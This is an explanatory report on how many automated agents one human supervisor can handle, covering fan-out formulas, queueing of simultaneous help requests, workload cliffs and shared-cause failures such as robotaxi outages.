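# When several of the agents one person supervises fail at once

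## One supervisor, many agents, and failures that come together

A person who supervises automated agents is responsible for many machines or programs that run themselves most of the time, and steps in when one of them needs help. One person can supervise a fairly large group as long as the agents need help one at a time, but sometimes several need it at once. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred driverless taxis of Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped at the same time on the roads of Wuhan. Gioino (2026) reported that some passengers could not get out for up to two hours.

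### Supervision by exception

When one person supervises twenty drones, the drones fly themselves and the person attends to whichever one sends a request or sets off an alarm. Engineers took this idea from management theory, where it is called management by exception. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) traces it back to the 1880s and to Frederick Taylor, who advised in 1911 that a manager should see only condensed reports in which an assistant had already marked whatever departed from past averages. Computers began doing the assistant's job in the mid-1970s.

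The difficulty is deciding what counts as an exception, which Dekker and Woods distinguish from an anomaly. They call a problem an exception when someone judges that whoever is handling it will not manage. An aircraft that meets a thunderstorm has an anomaly, but if its crew is already steering around the storm, the controller has nothing to do. An alarm set to go off when a measurement crosses a threshold detects anomalies, and is typically too early or too late. A count of requests therefore leaves out part of the supervisor's work, which is finding out whether an agent is coping.

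Here, an agent is any automated system that acts by itself between interventions. It is nominal while it works within the conditions its designers planned for, and off-nominal outside them. An agent can be off-nominal without being broken, as when a self-driving car in perfect order meets a flooded street and its software has no safe way to deal with water. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) similarly distinguishes technical failures, such as a hardware fault or a software error, from interaction failures, which come from uncertainty about the surroundings or the people in them. A group is in partial degradation when some of its agents are off-nominal and the rest still work normally. This state is awkward to supervise because the person has to help the agents in trouble and still notice if another one becomes off-nominal.

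Some kinds of help take more of a supervisor's attention than others. In remote assistance, the supervisor answers a question or gives advice, and the agent keeps control. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has a "fleet response" team that answers questions from the cars' driving software, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). In a takeover, the supervisor controls the agent directly, which usually leaves little attention for anything else. *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* (Lacher, 2025) collects ideas from a NASA working group on remote pilots who look after several aircraft at once. One idea is that an aircraft in an emergency might go back to having its own pilot. If three pilots were looking after five aircraft each, one emergency would leave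 the other two pilots with seven each, and a second at the same time would leave one pilot with thirteen.

While this goes on, the group is in mixed-mode operation, meaning that some agents run automatically while a person runs or assists others. Dekker and Woods asked four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher to work through such a case, set in a future airspace where aircraft choose their own routes. One aircraft had lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude, and rush-hour traffic was on the way. One controller objected that taking direct control of every incoming aircraft would be "a mad scramble". Taking control of only the leading aircraft seemed little better, because nobody could know what the aircraft behind them would do, and one controller thought a partial takeover might even bring aircraft together. The group never agreed on a course of action. A single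 session around a still picture of a radar screen, with no time pressure, is weak evidence of how controllers would perform, but these four averaged nearly fourteen years in the job and gave a specific reason for objecting to a mix.

### A fixed group or a shared pool

People discussing "one person, many agents" tend to confuse two arrangements. In one, each person supervises a fixed group of agents and no others. In the other, several people form a pool and answer requests from a whole fleet. The usual notation does little to distinguish them. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* uses 1:N for one operator with several aircraft and m:N for several operators with several aircraft, but three operators with fifteen aircraft may have five each, or may all take calls from any of the fifteen. *A Queuing Theory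 Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, from NASA, describes a joint arrangement in which the whole team manages all the flights.

A supervisor with a fixed group of agents can follow them and knows roughly what each was doing a minute ago, but may have three agents waiting while a colleague has none. Pooling the agents evens out the load, but whoever picks up a request may have to work out the situation first. Pooling also changes what a staffing ratio means. If a company has forty cars for each remote operator on duty, an operator isn't necessarily watching forty cars, and most of the time nobody may be watching a given car.

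Fan-out, the number of agents one person can serve without loss of performance, applies to the fixed group. *Teams*, a survey of human–robot interaction, mentions an alternative that suits the pool better: how many people a given number of robots needs if the people can hand robots over to each other.

### Twenty agents that each need help 5% of the time

Whether failures are independent matters more than almost anything else about a group, and a small calculation shows why. Take twenty agents, each of which needs help 5% of the time. On average one of them needs help at any moment. If they fail independently, the chance that four or more need help together is

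$$P(K \ge 4) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.05^{k}\, 0.95^{20-k} \approx 0.016,$$

or about 1.6% of the time. Now let one shared cause account for every failure. Each agent still needs help 5% of the time and the average is still one, but for 95% of the time nobody needs anything, and for the other 5% all twenty do.

Real groups fall somewhere in between, so the table adds a case in which a shared cause puts all twenty agents off-nominal 1% of the time. Separate problems account for the rest of the 5% of the time that each agent is off-nominal.

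| | All failures independent | Shared cause 1% of the time | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number needing help | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody needs help | 35.8% | 43.4% | 95% |
| One to three need help | 62.6% | 54.8% | 0% |
| Four or more need help | 1.6% | 1.8% | 5% |
| All twenty need help | practically never | 1% | 5% |

The middle column is the troubling one. A manager who tracked how often four or more agents needed help at once would see 1.8%, compared with the 1.6% expected if failures were independent, and would probably not be concerned. But when this happens in the partly shared group, about 13 agents need help on average, roughly three times the 4.2 in the independent group.

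Pooling supervisors works well when agents fail independently but barely helps when they fail from a shared cause. Suppose ten people supervise two hundred agents, each person can help one agent at a time, and each agent again has a 5% chance of needing help at any moment. If the agents are split into ten fixed groups, an average of 3.6 are waiting at any moment while some supervisors are idle. In a single pool, an average of 1.2 are waiting. If one cause stops all two hundred, 190 wait under either arrangement. These figures are snapshots that understate the waiting because they hold the 5% constant. An agent that has to wait needs help for longer, which raises the share of agents needing help when supervisors are already busiest.

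*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) works out the same contrast for the whole United States. Suppose a driverless car needs help once in 397 hours of driving, the rate at which Waymo's cars disengaged in California in 2018, and each call takes five minutes. Then 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the country. Boston has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at any moment, which would keep about 31 operators busy at that rate. If all of those vehicles needed a remote driver at once, all 19,072 operators, on shift or off, could cover only about one in eight. The 2018 rate is old, but a lower rate would not close this gap. It may well widen it, since a company with fewer requests has reason to hire fewer operators.

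Much of the theory nonetheless assumes that the agents are independent. *Teams* describes fan-out as an upper bound for robots that are independent and alike. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (2021) also treats robots as independent in its model of a few operators shared among many robots. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), by contrast, calculates how many remote operators a fleet of driverless taxis needs when requests come in batches.

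### Where shared failures come from

A common cause is a single event that takes several agents out of normal operation at once. The main ones are weather, power cuts, lost communications, shared software faults and congestion. Heavy rain and local flooding led Waymo to suspend its service in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several cars had caused traffic jams because they could not get through the water. Power and communications can also fail together, as in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Dark traffic signals set off what Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) calls a "concentrated spike" in requests, and cellular networks also went down, according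 to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). An event like this increases the number of requests while cutting the connection needed to answer them.

A software fault can stop several agents at once, without any outside event, if they run the same program or depend on the same servers. The Wuhan stoppage may be an example, since police attributed it to a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

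Congestion is an unusual shared cause because the agents help create it. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of one Waymo traffic jam. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars before others, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. In the table, a shared cause comes from outside and affects every agent once, but on a street one stopped car can cause another to stop.

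### What an agent does while it waits

An agent that gets no help goes into a fallback state, such as holding position or pulling over. How well one supervisor can handle simultaneous failures depends heavily on how safe that state is. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, show this with one operator and three vehicles that cannot get through traffic circles on their own. The operator can drive only one at a time. If the vehicles must keep moving, the operator has to space them in advance so that no two are in traffic circles at the same time. If the surrounding traffic can shrink those gaps, the vehicles have to cross the city one by one, and the operator gains nothing from having three. But if the vehicles can pull over, each can wait before the circle until the operator is free, so the operator can help them in turn even when they need help at the same time.

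When many agents fail at once, some may wait a long time for their supervisor. Nickerson and Skiena cite an average of 161 seconds per intervention from an earlier study of remote driving. At that pace, one person with twenty stopped cars would take 51 minutes to reach the last one. Such a delay could be an inconvenience or a disaster, depending on the setting.

Drones that deliver goods or survey land can wait by hovering or circling until the battery runs low. They must be able to do this without contact, since a drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive instructions. Their operators seem to want that independence in ordinary flight too. Aerospace America reported that operators in simulations at NASA's Langley Research Center said they could not monitor several aircraft at once and would need automation for the routine parts so they would be free for emergencies.

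Robotaxis carry passengers through city streets without a driver. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that they generally stop and ask for remote assistance when they are unsure. Engineers call an acceptable stopped state a minimal risk condition, and Smith has argued for years that the concept needs a minimum standard that would rule out pausing in a live traffic lane in a way no human driver would. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that some cars stood in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic moving on both sides. A car's battery also limits how long it can wait. BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) describes how Waymo cars caught in gridlock after the city's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026 apparently ran out of power and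 were stranded.

En-route air traffic control handles aircraft cruising between airports. Proposals for its future assign some of these aircraft to automation and others to a controller. An airliner cannot stop in midair, and it can circle in a holding pattern only while it has fuel to spare. Circling also takes up airspace that other aircraft need.

AI software agents write code or do office tasks for a person, who often has several running at once. Most can pause for hours without physical risk, though a paused agent may leave a job half done that other work depends on. An agent that goes wrong without detecting it is a greater worry, because it carries on working and its failure is harder to notice than a car stopped in a junction.

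When one cause makes several agents fail at once, the outcome therefore depends partly on the people and partly on how long the agents can go without help. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators guiding automated vehicles past road works, found that people could handle several requests in parallel within limits, and attributed those limits less to the operator than to how long a vehicle can go unattended and how many missed requests are acceptable. Three questions remain. The first is whether the supervisor's performance declines gradually as more agents need help, or holds up and then collapses at a workload cliff, a point past which a little more demand does a lot of damage. The second is triage, or which agents should get help first and which should wait or stop. The third is whether the operation is stable once part of the group is running by hand, meaning that the number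 of waiting agents falls back after the disturbance, or whether waiting agents create new problems faster than people can clear them.

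## How many agents one person can serve on average

The standard estimate of how many agents one person can supervise is based on how long an agent runs without help and how long the help takes. Suppose a delivery drone flies acceptably for 19 minutes before it needs attention, and the supervisor then spends one minute on it. In those 19 minutes, the supervisor can give a minute each to 19 other drones, so the limit is twenty. Each drone takes 5% of the supervisor's time, so supervising twenty leaves no spare time.

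### Fan-out from two times

Researchers call the 19 minutes the neglect time and the one minute the interaction time. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define neglect time as the expected time a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a threshold. Interaction time is the expected time the person then needs to bring the robot back up. Writing these as $NT$ and $IT$, fan-out is

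$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1 = \frac{19}{1} + 1 = 20.$$

The ratio counts the other agents that fit into one agent's neglect time, and the "plus one" is that agent itself.

Two years earlier Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, had reached the same result from the person's side. They began with robot attention demand ($RAD$), the fraction of a person's time that one robot uses up, and took fan-out as its inverse:

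$$RAD = \frac{IE}{IE + NT}, \qquad FO = \frac{1}{RAD} = \frac{IE + NT}{IE}.$$

$IE$ stands for interaction effort. They preferred "effort" to "time" because nobody can see when a person is thinking about a particular robot. For the drones, $RAD$ is 1/20.

In 2004 Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, replaced neglect time with activity time ($AT$), which is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command:

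$$FO = \frac{AT}{IT}, \qquad AT = O \times IT + NT.$$

$O$ is the share of the interaction during which the robot keeps working. If a drone flies on while the supervisor redirects it, $O = 1$, activity time is 20 minutes and fan-out is 20. If it hovers until the supervisor has finished, $O = 0$ and fan-out is 19, because one drone is always hovering. This version counts the agents working at any moment, which is slightly different from the number a person supervises.

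Olsen and Wood made the change because neglect time was hard to measure. They had put simulated robots at random places in a maze and timed how long each ran before it got stuck. These times were much longer than in actual use, because users saw dead ends coming and redirected the robots early. Users also set short, safe goals because they did not trust the robots to sort out small problems.

Neglect time also depends on how well the agent has to perform. When Crandall and colleagues made people ignore simulated robots for 30 seconds, a robot following a list of waypoints was still working at about 40% of its capacity, while one that needed an instruction at every junction had nearly stopped. Requiring better performance shortens an agent's neglect time and lowers its fan-out.

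Interaction time is not constant either. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. They expected choosing and understanding to take longer as the group grows. If supervising the twenty drones lengthened each interaction from one minute to a minute and a half, fan-out would drop from 20 to below 14. The evidence for such an effect is mixed. When Olsen and Wood sped up one type of robot so that people could keep fewer of them going, the effort per robot fell by a bit over a quarter, as one would expect if large groups required extra attention. A later experiment found interactions about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two, though its display flagged the robots that needed input, which left people with less choosing to do.

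Some limits have little to do with these times. In *FleetScape* (2026), expert pilots supervised drones on a three-dimensional mixed-reality table. With more than about ten drones, visual clutter and mental load made them lose track of the situation. The study was exploratory, but it is a reason for caution about any formula that would allow twenty or fifty drones because each one rarely needs help.

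### Adding the time agents spend waiting

A fan-out of 20 requires a supervisor who turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the delays that people cause. An agent may wait while the supervisor reorients to its problem and decides what to do. It may wait in a queue while the supervisor helps another agent, or it may wait because the supervisor has not noticed that it needs anything. Cummings and Mitchell left reorientation and decision-making inside interaction time, since they could not tell from mouse clicks when a person had finished reorienting. The rest became a separate waiting time:

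$$WT = \sum_{i=1}^{X} WTQ_i + \sum_{j=1}^{Y} WTSA_j, \qquad FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1.$$

$WTQ$ is time in the queue, and $X$ is the number of queues that form. $WTSA$ is time spent waiting because the supervisor has lost situation awareness (their grasp of what is going on), and $Y$ is the number of periods in which that happens.

Small waits have a large effect in this formula. If each drone waits an average of one minute, fan-out falls from 20 to 10.5.

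Cummings and Mitchell estimated the waits from twelve people supervising four simulated military drones. Under high workload, including the waits cut predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the kind of computer support people had. The delivery drones would lose 36% of their fan-out if they each waited about 37 seconds, and 67% if they each waited a little under two and a half minutes.

Most of the waiting came from needs that nobody had noticed. Such a wait lasted 264 seconds on average, compared with 35 seconds for a wait in the queue and 82 seconds for the interaction itself. Unnoticed needs made up 63% of all waiting when workload was low and 72% when it was high. The 36% loss is perhaps more striking because it comes from the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the person objected within 30 seconds. Although automation had taken over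 much of the routine work, people still failed to notice that a drone needed a new plan. But only three of the twelve people used that version, so the exact percentage means little.

The formula also probably gives answers that are too low, because it counts some minutes twice. While one agent waits in a queue, the supervisor is busy with another, and that work is already included in the other agent's interaction time. The formula then adds the queue time to the denominator as well. Time lost to unnoticed needs is not counted twice, because Cummings and Mitchell recorded it only when the person was doing nothing else. They offered the result as a more cautious upper limit, not as a prediction of the exact number of vehicles a person could control.

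### Why the measured number moves

If neglect time depended only on the robot, measuring it in a small group would be enough to predict what happens in a large one. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested this with twelve people who each controlled two, four, six and eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze and get out before it blew up. The number of objects collected rose as the group grew to six robots, then levelled off. People also lost noticeably more robots with six or eight than with two or four. Crandall and Cummings put the best group size at four to six and checked whether four published methods would have predicted it.

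None of the methods did so consistently. The basic formula, $NT/IT + 1$, gave higher estimates when a person had more robots, and its estimates fell between four and six only when the measurements came from groups of six or eight. Counting active robots had the same weakness. The version with waiting times gave similar estimates for every group size, but they were too low. A method from Crandall and colleagues that also uses how well the robots perform predicted three robots from most group sizes and five from one. Each of the two experimenters had helped devise one of these methods, which makes the poor results more believable.

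The basic formula failed because neglect time grew with the number of robots. People with only two robots had time to micromanage them, which cut neglect periods short, while people with eight let the robots run until they reached their goals, which were also farther away. The measured neglect time therefore depended partly on how busy the person was.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by splitting neglect time into how long the robot can run by itself and how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, called potential fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below that limit the more the person's estimate differs from what the robot can do. If the delivery drones can fly unattended for 19 minutes but a nervous supervisor thinks each one needs attention after nine, potential fan-out is 20 and actual fan-out is about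 10.

In their study, the new model predicted fan-out better than the two most common older models, both of which overestimated it. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) repeated the comparison in a different test setting and again found the new model more accurate. After correction for measurement error, its predictions also stayed within a fixed limit, while those of the older models could grow without limit. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, reports three experiments in which the model was significantly more accurate than its predecessors. The paper also extends the model to commands that go to a whole group of agents at once. Group commands let a person handle more agents but make it harder to see and direct each one. The people who developed the model ran all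 these tests, and the developers of the older models also reported good results for theirs.

The split matters when agents fail together, although the experiments were about fan-out in general. A storm changes what the drones can do at once, but the supervisor's expectations are still based on weeks of good weather. For a while, the supervisor will probably check too seldom and miss drones that need help. After a few bad surprises, the supervisor may instead check too often. Olsen and Goodrich found that people leave robots alone for less time when they trust them less, so a supervisor who has just seen four drones fail may start checking the healthy ones as well, adding work when the failed drones already need attention.

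### A group at its fan-out has no slack

The fan-out formula uses only averages, so its result is the same whether agents fail separately or together. Crandall and colleagues assume that robots are independent, meaning that no robot can do another's job and that one robot's performance does not depend on another's. Two drones on separate routes are independent in this sense even if the same thunderstorm stops both.

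In these models, a shared disturbance is a shorter neglect time for every agent at once. Suppose strong wind means that each delivery drone needs attention after nine minutes instead of 19. Fan-out is now

$$FO = \frac{9}{1} + 1 = 10,$$

and the supervisor still has twenty drones. Each now needs a minute of attention every ten minutes, so twenty minutes of work come due in every ten. The supervisor can serve only one drone a minute, which means that each drone gets its turn every twenty minutes and spends ten of them waiting. At any moment nine drones are flying normally, one is getting help and ten are waiting. In general, the average number waiting is at least the size of the group minus its new fan-out.

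| Neglect time of every drone | Fan-out | Waiting in a group of 20 | Waiting in a group of 14 | Waiting in a group of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 minutes (normal) | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 minutes | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 minutes | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 minutes | 5 | 15 | 9 | 5 |

These figures are minimums that assume drones need attention at perfectly regular intervals. With random timing (exponentially distributed neglect and interaction times), an average of 2.7 of the twenty drones would be waiting even in normal weather, an effect studied in queueing theory.

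The group of 14 reflects a common rule of thumb that a supervisor's utilisation, the share of their time that tasks take up, should not exceed 70%. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse above that level. Fourteen drones at 5% each take up exactly 70%. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, also found signs in a computer simulation that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. The spare 30% is plenty when one drone needs attention more often than usual, but it runs out if every drone's neglect time falls by about a third, from 19 minutes to 13.

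Experiments have produced falls of that size without breaking any robots. Olsen and Wood gave people 18 simulated robots to run in mazes where obstacles filled either 22% or 35% of the space. For the most capable robots, which planned their own way around nearby obstacles, the harder maze cut activity time by 40% and fan-out from 9.09 to 5.11. The simplest robots lost only about a fifth of their fan-out, which was under two even in the easier maze. If the delivery drones lost 40% of their activity time, their fan-out would be about 12, and even the group of 14 would be too large.

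The robots that gained most from easy conditions therefore also lost most when conditions got harder. This compares just two conditions, with eight people in each race, so it may not hold generally. A company that gives each supervisor more agents because the agents have become more capable should check whether they remain so in harder conditions.

The supervisor's spare time runs out almost as quickly when only some of the 14 drones are in the wind. If each affected drone needs attention every four minutes, it takes 20% of the supervisor's time instead of 5%. Two such drones raise utilisation from 70% to 100%, and a third makes the group unmanageable, even though the other eleven are still flying normally.

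A takeover can do the same with a single agent. Crandall and colleagues give a test for groups whose members differ: every agent's neglect time must be long enough for the person to deal with all the others,

$$NT_i \ge \sum_{j \ne i} IT_j \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

After visiting one of 14 normal drones, the supervisor needs 13 minutes to serve the others, well within the 19 available. If one drone needs the supervisor to fly it for ten minutes, each of the remaining drones must wait 22 minutes, and the group fails the test. The test assumes that the supervisor visits every agent once per round, so it is too strict for one who goes back to an urgent case early. Whether going back early helps depends on which agent the supervisor picks, and a ratio of averages doesn't show which one to pick.

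People still use averages of this kind to estimate workload. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots that teach themselves tasks such as fitting a disk over a rod, measured how long a person spent rescuing one robot and multiplied by ten to estimate the workload of one operator with ten robots. The operator would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. By the same arithmetic, one person could serve 32 robots on the most demanding task and well over 100 on the easiest. The paper notes that its averages set no upper limit on how many alerts may arrive together or how long a robot may wait. It suggests staggering the robots' work to spread out the alerts, which might well help with routine rescues but would not help with a power cut.

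### What the averages are still good for

Fan-out works better for comparing designs than for setting a group's size. Olsen and Wood shrank the display so that people had to scroll around the maze, and the effort per robot rose by 25% to 46%. A measurement like that can show a designer which of two screens is better, even if neither screen's result would hold outside the laboratory.

Crandall and colleagues' predictions were similarly useful for groups of three robots with different mixes of automation. They measured people controlling one or two robots, predicted how long each mix would take to find nine goals, and then had 24 other people try it. The predicted ranking of the mixes was almost identical to the observed one. The largest errors came in the hardest mazes with the least automated robots, where people finished sooner than predicted. Those people had too much to do, so they stationed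 robots in different parts of the maze and ignored any robot with no goal nearby. This worked because any robot could collect any goal and an idle one came to no harm, but an overloaded supervisor of passenger vehicles could not ignore one in the same way.

The formulas can also serve as a stress test if the times come from bad conditions. A company that knows its drones need attention every nine minutes in strong wind can see from the table that one person should supervise no more than ten, even if the yearly average allows more. Slowing the drones down might recover some of the lost capacity. When Olsen and Wood's simplest robots ran at a third of their top speed, their activity time about doubled and fan-out rose from 0.89 to 2.54. But if all the drones stop at once, neglect time is zero and the formula gives a fan-out of one. The outcome then depends on how quickly the supervisor can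 work through the queue.

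## What simultaneous requests do to waiting times and recovery

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how long a supervisor needs to work through a backlog of requests. It treats the supervisor as a server and each request as a customer. If one supervisor has 40 agents that each ask for help once per hour of running time, and each request takes one minute, the requests take up 40 minutes of every hour. Utilisation is then about 67%, just under the 70% rule of thumb.

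Some agents will wait even on an ordinary day, because requests sometimes bunch up by chance. If the gaps between requests and the handling times are both exponentially distributed, an agent waits about a minute and a half on average before the supervisor gets to it, and six or more agents need help at once a little under 5% of the time.

Waits grow quickly as spare time runs out. In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, Saephan and Sadler simulated one remote pilot who makes the radio calls for four to twelve air taxis. With four aircraft, the pilot was busy 28% of the time and a call waited six seconds on average. With ten, the pilot was busy 68% of the time, about the same as for the 40 agents, and the average wait was 30 seconds. With twelve, the pilot was busy 80% of the time and the wait nearly doubled, to 56 seconds.

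### Clearing a burst of fifteen

Suppose a brief radio failure makes 15 of the 40 agents ask for help at once. The supervisor handles 60 requests an hour, so those 15 would take 15 minutes if no others arrived. The simplest estimate treats the queue as open, meaning that new requests keep arriving at 40 an hour however many agents are already waiting. The backlog then shrinks by 20 an hour and takes 45 minutes to clear.

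That is too pessimistic if a waiting agent makes no new requests. Let $n$ be the number of agents waiting, including the one getting help. Only $40-n$ agents are still running, and they make $40-n$ requests an hour. With $t$ in minutes,

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \frac{40-n}{60} - 1 = -\frac{20+n}{60},$$

and the time to go from 15 to zero is

$$t = 60\,\ln\frac{20+15}{20} \approx 34 \text{ minutes}.$$

The supervisor handles about 34 requests in that time, 15 from the burst and 19 new ones. Both estimates use averages and ignore chance.

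Which estimate is closer depends on the agents' fallback state. A drone that hovers until someone helps it makes no further requests, so 34 minutes is about right. An air taxi in the NASA simulation flies on to its next checkpoint, where another call is due whether or not the pilot has made the last one. Waiting doesn't reduce demand from agents like that, so 45 minutes is the better guess.

Recovery time depends heavily on how much slack the supervisor had before the burst. With 54 agents instead of 40, normal utilisation would be 90%, and the same burst of 15 would take 75 minutes to clear, even if agents make no new requests while they wait.

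Total delay also grows faster than the size of the burst. In the open-queue estimate, 30 requests take twice as long to clear as 15. Because twice as many agents are also waiting, they lose four times as much working time in total, over 22 hours compared with under six.

### More requests than one person can handle

A storm or a bad software update may also make every agent send requests more often for a while. If each of the 40 agents sends one every 30 minutes, they send 80 an hour when all are running, and the supervisor can handle 60. If waiting agents stop sending requests, the backlog grows to about 10 agents and stays there, because the 30 still running send only 60 requests an hour. In an open queue, where requests would keep arriving at the full rate, the backlog would grow by 20 an hour for as long as the surge lasted.

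If each request also takes 1.5 minutes, the supervisor handles 40 an hour. That is enough to keep 20 agents running, so about 20 others are waiting. Each stop then lasts about 30 minutes, compared with about 10 minutes when 10 agents are waiting. The wait triples while the number waiting only doubles because the supervisor also takes longer on each request.

The supervisor can recover from this overload. Once each agent goes back to one request an hour and handling time returns to one minute, a backlog of 20 clears in about 42 minutes. As long as the handling time and the request rate do not depend on the backlog, the backlog has only one level to settle at, so it returns to normal after conditions do.

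### How a group gets stuck

A workload cliff becomes possible when the backlog itself slows the supervisor down. Suppose each agent again makes one request an hour, and each request takes one minute to handle while five or fewer agents are waiting but 2.5 minutes when more are, perhaps because the supervisor has lost track of what each agent was doing. The supervisor can handle 60 requests an hour at the faster pace and 24 at the slower one.

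| Agents waiting | New requests per hour | Requests handled per hour | Change in backlog per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 60 | −24 |
| 5 | 35 | 60 | −25 |
| 6 | 34 | 24 | +10 |
| 8 | 32 | 24 | +8 |
| 12 | 28 | 24 | +4 |
| 16 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 24 | −4 |

A burst of 4 requests clears in about 11 minutes. A burst of 8 drops the supervisor to the slower pace, and new requests then arrive faster than the supervisor can handle them. The backlog grows to about 13 after an hour and 15 after two. It levels off at 16, when the 24 agents still running make requests only as fast as the supervisor handles them. A backlog that starts at 20 shrinks to 16 and stays there.

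At that point, whatever caused the burst is over and each agent again asks for help once an hour, but the supervisor is working without a break and each stop lasts 40 minutes. Increasing the burst from 5 requests to 6 raises the number of agents left waiting from 0 to 16.

Normal utilisation in this group was 67%, so the 70% rule did not protect it. A group of 29, with normal utilisation of 48%, would avoid this trap because even with six agents waiting, the other 23 would make fewer than 24 requests an hour.

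Temporary help is enough to undo the damage from a temporary burst. If a colleague joins and works at the same slow pace, the two of them cut the backlog from 16 to five in about 37 minutes, after which one person can cope alone. The supervisor could also reach that point by deliberately stopping some of the running agents.

The speeds in this example are invented, but the mechanism is well established in queueing theory. *Service Systems with Slowdowns* (Dong, Feldman and Yom-Tov, 2015) analysed service centres with many servers who work more slowly when the centre is crowded. When the slowdown was mild, adjusting the number of staff restored normal performance. When it was strong, the centre switched at random between good and bad performance, which the paper calls bistability. The proposed remedy is to limit how many customers may enter.

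### A test for stability

Mixed-mode operation is stable after a given burst if the number of waiting agents falls back to its normal level. When $n$ agents are waiting, new requests arrive at rate $r(n)$ and the supervisor handles them at rate $h(n)$, so the backlog shrinks if $r(n) < h(n)$. The group recovers if this holds for every $n$ from just above the normal level up to the size of the burst. The 40-agent group meets this condition for a burst of 4 or 5 but not for a larger one.

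The word *normal* in the definition matters because 16 waiting agents is also a stable level in the engineer's usual sense. Just below 16, $r(n)$ is greater than $h(n)$, and just above 16 it is smaller, so small changes die away and the group stays stuck.

A common definition of stability in queueing theory is too weak here. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, call a queue stable if the number of waiting tasks does not grow without limit. That suits a supervisor who receives tasks from an endless outside source. But 40 agents that each make one request at a time can never have more than 40 requests waiting, so the group would count as stable even if all 40 were stuck.

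The test also uses averages, whereas real request and handling times vary randomly. With that variation, a burst of 4 still clears about 85% of the time, and a burst of 8 leads to 16 agents waiting before it clears about two times in three. More worryingly, the queue can grow without a burst, so a company might never find an incident that explains the delays. Starting with no agents waiting, random variation alone brings the number to 16 in about five hours on average, and it then takes about 14 hours to fall back to five. In the long run, more than five agents would be waiting about 84% of the time.

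*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) studies computer services that stay overloaded after a surge has passed. Roughly, it defines a system as metastable if it has separate sets of states and moving between them takes far longer than settling into one. By that standard, the 40-agent group is a mild case, because chance alone moves it from one level to the other within hours. Larger groups with the same proportions would switch less often but stay stuck for longer.

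### What slows a supervisor down

The sudden jump in handling time from one minute to 2.5 made the sums easy, but a gradual slowdown can have the same effect. Suppose handling a request takes one minute, plus a fixed percentage of that minute for each waiting agent. At 5% per agent, the group recovers from any burst. At 10%, a backlog above 10 slowly grows to 20. At 15%, a backlog above about five grows to about 29 and stays there. A difference of a few seconds per waiting agent therefore determines whether the group can get stuck, so it would be useful to know how much real supervisors slow down.

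A supervisor needs time to reorient to an agent after a long gap, and stress may add to the delay by making them check things twice or forget where they were. The problems may also get harder to fix while the agents wait, as when a drone has drifted off course or traffic has built up around a stopped car.

People seem to lose time to divided attention when they are busy. In an experiment reported in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010), 74 people supervised mixed teams of simulated unmanned vehicles. The higher a person's utilisation, the longer vehicles waited because of lapses in that person's attention. Adding this relation to a computer model of the task made the model reproduce the results more accurately and improved its predictions for other mixes of vehicles. This is evidence against models that assume supervisors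 work equally well at 50% and 95% utilisation.

The experiment does not show whether a group can get stuck, because longer waits do not always mean slower handling. If a supervisor overlooks one drone while helping another, the first drone waits longer but the supervisor still handles 60 requests an hour. A group can get stuck only if the supervisor loses time when they are handling no request, for example by searching the screen for the next problem. The experiment also related attention delays to how busy people were, which is not quite the same as how many vehicles were waiting.
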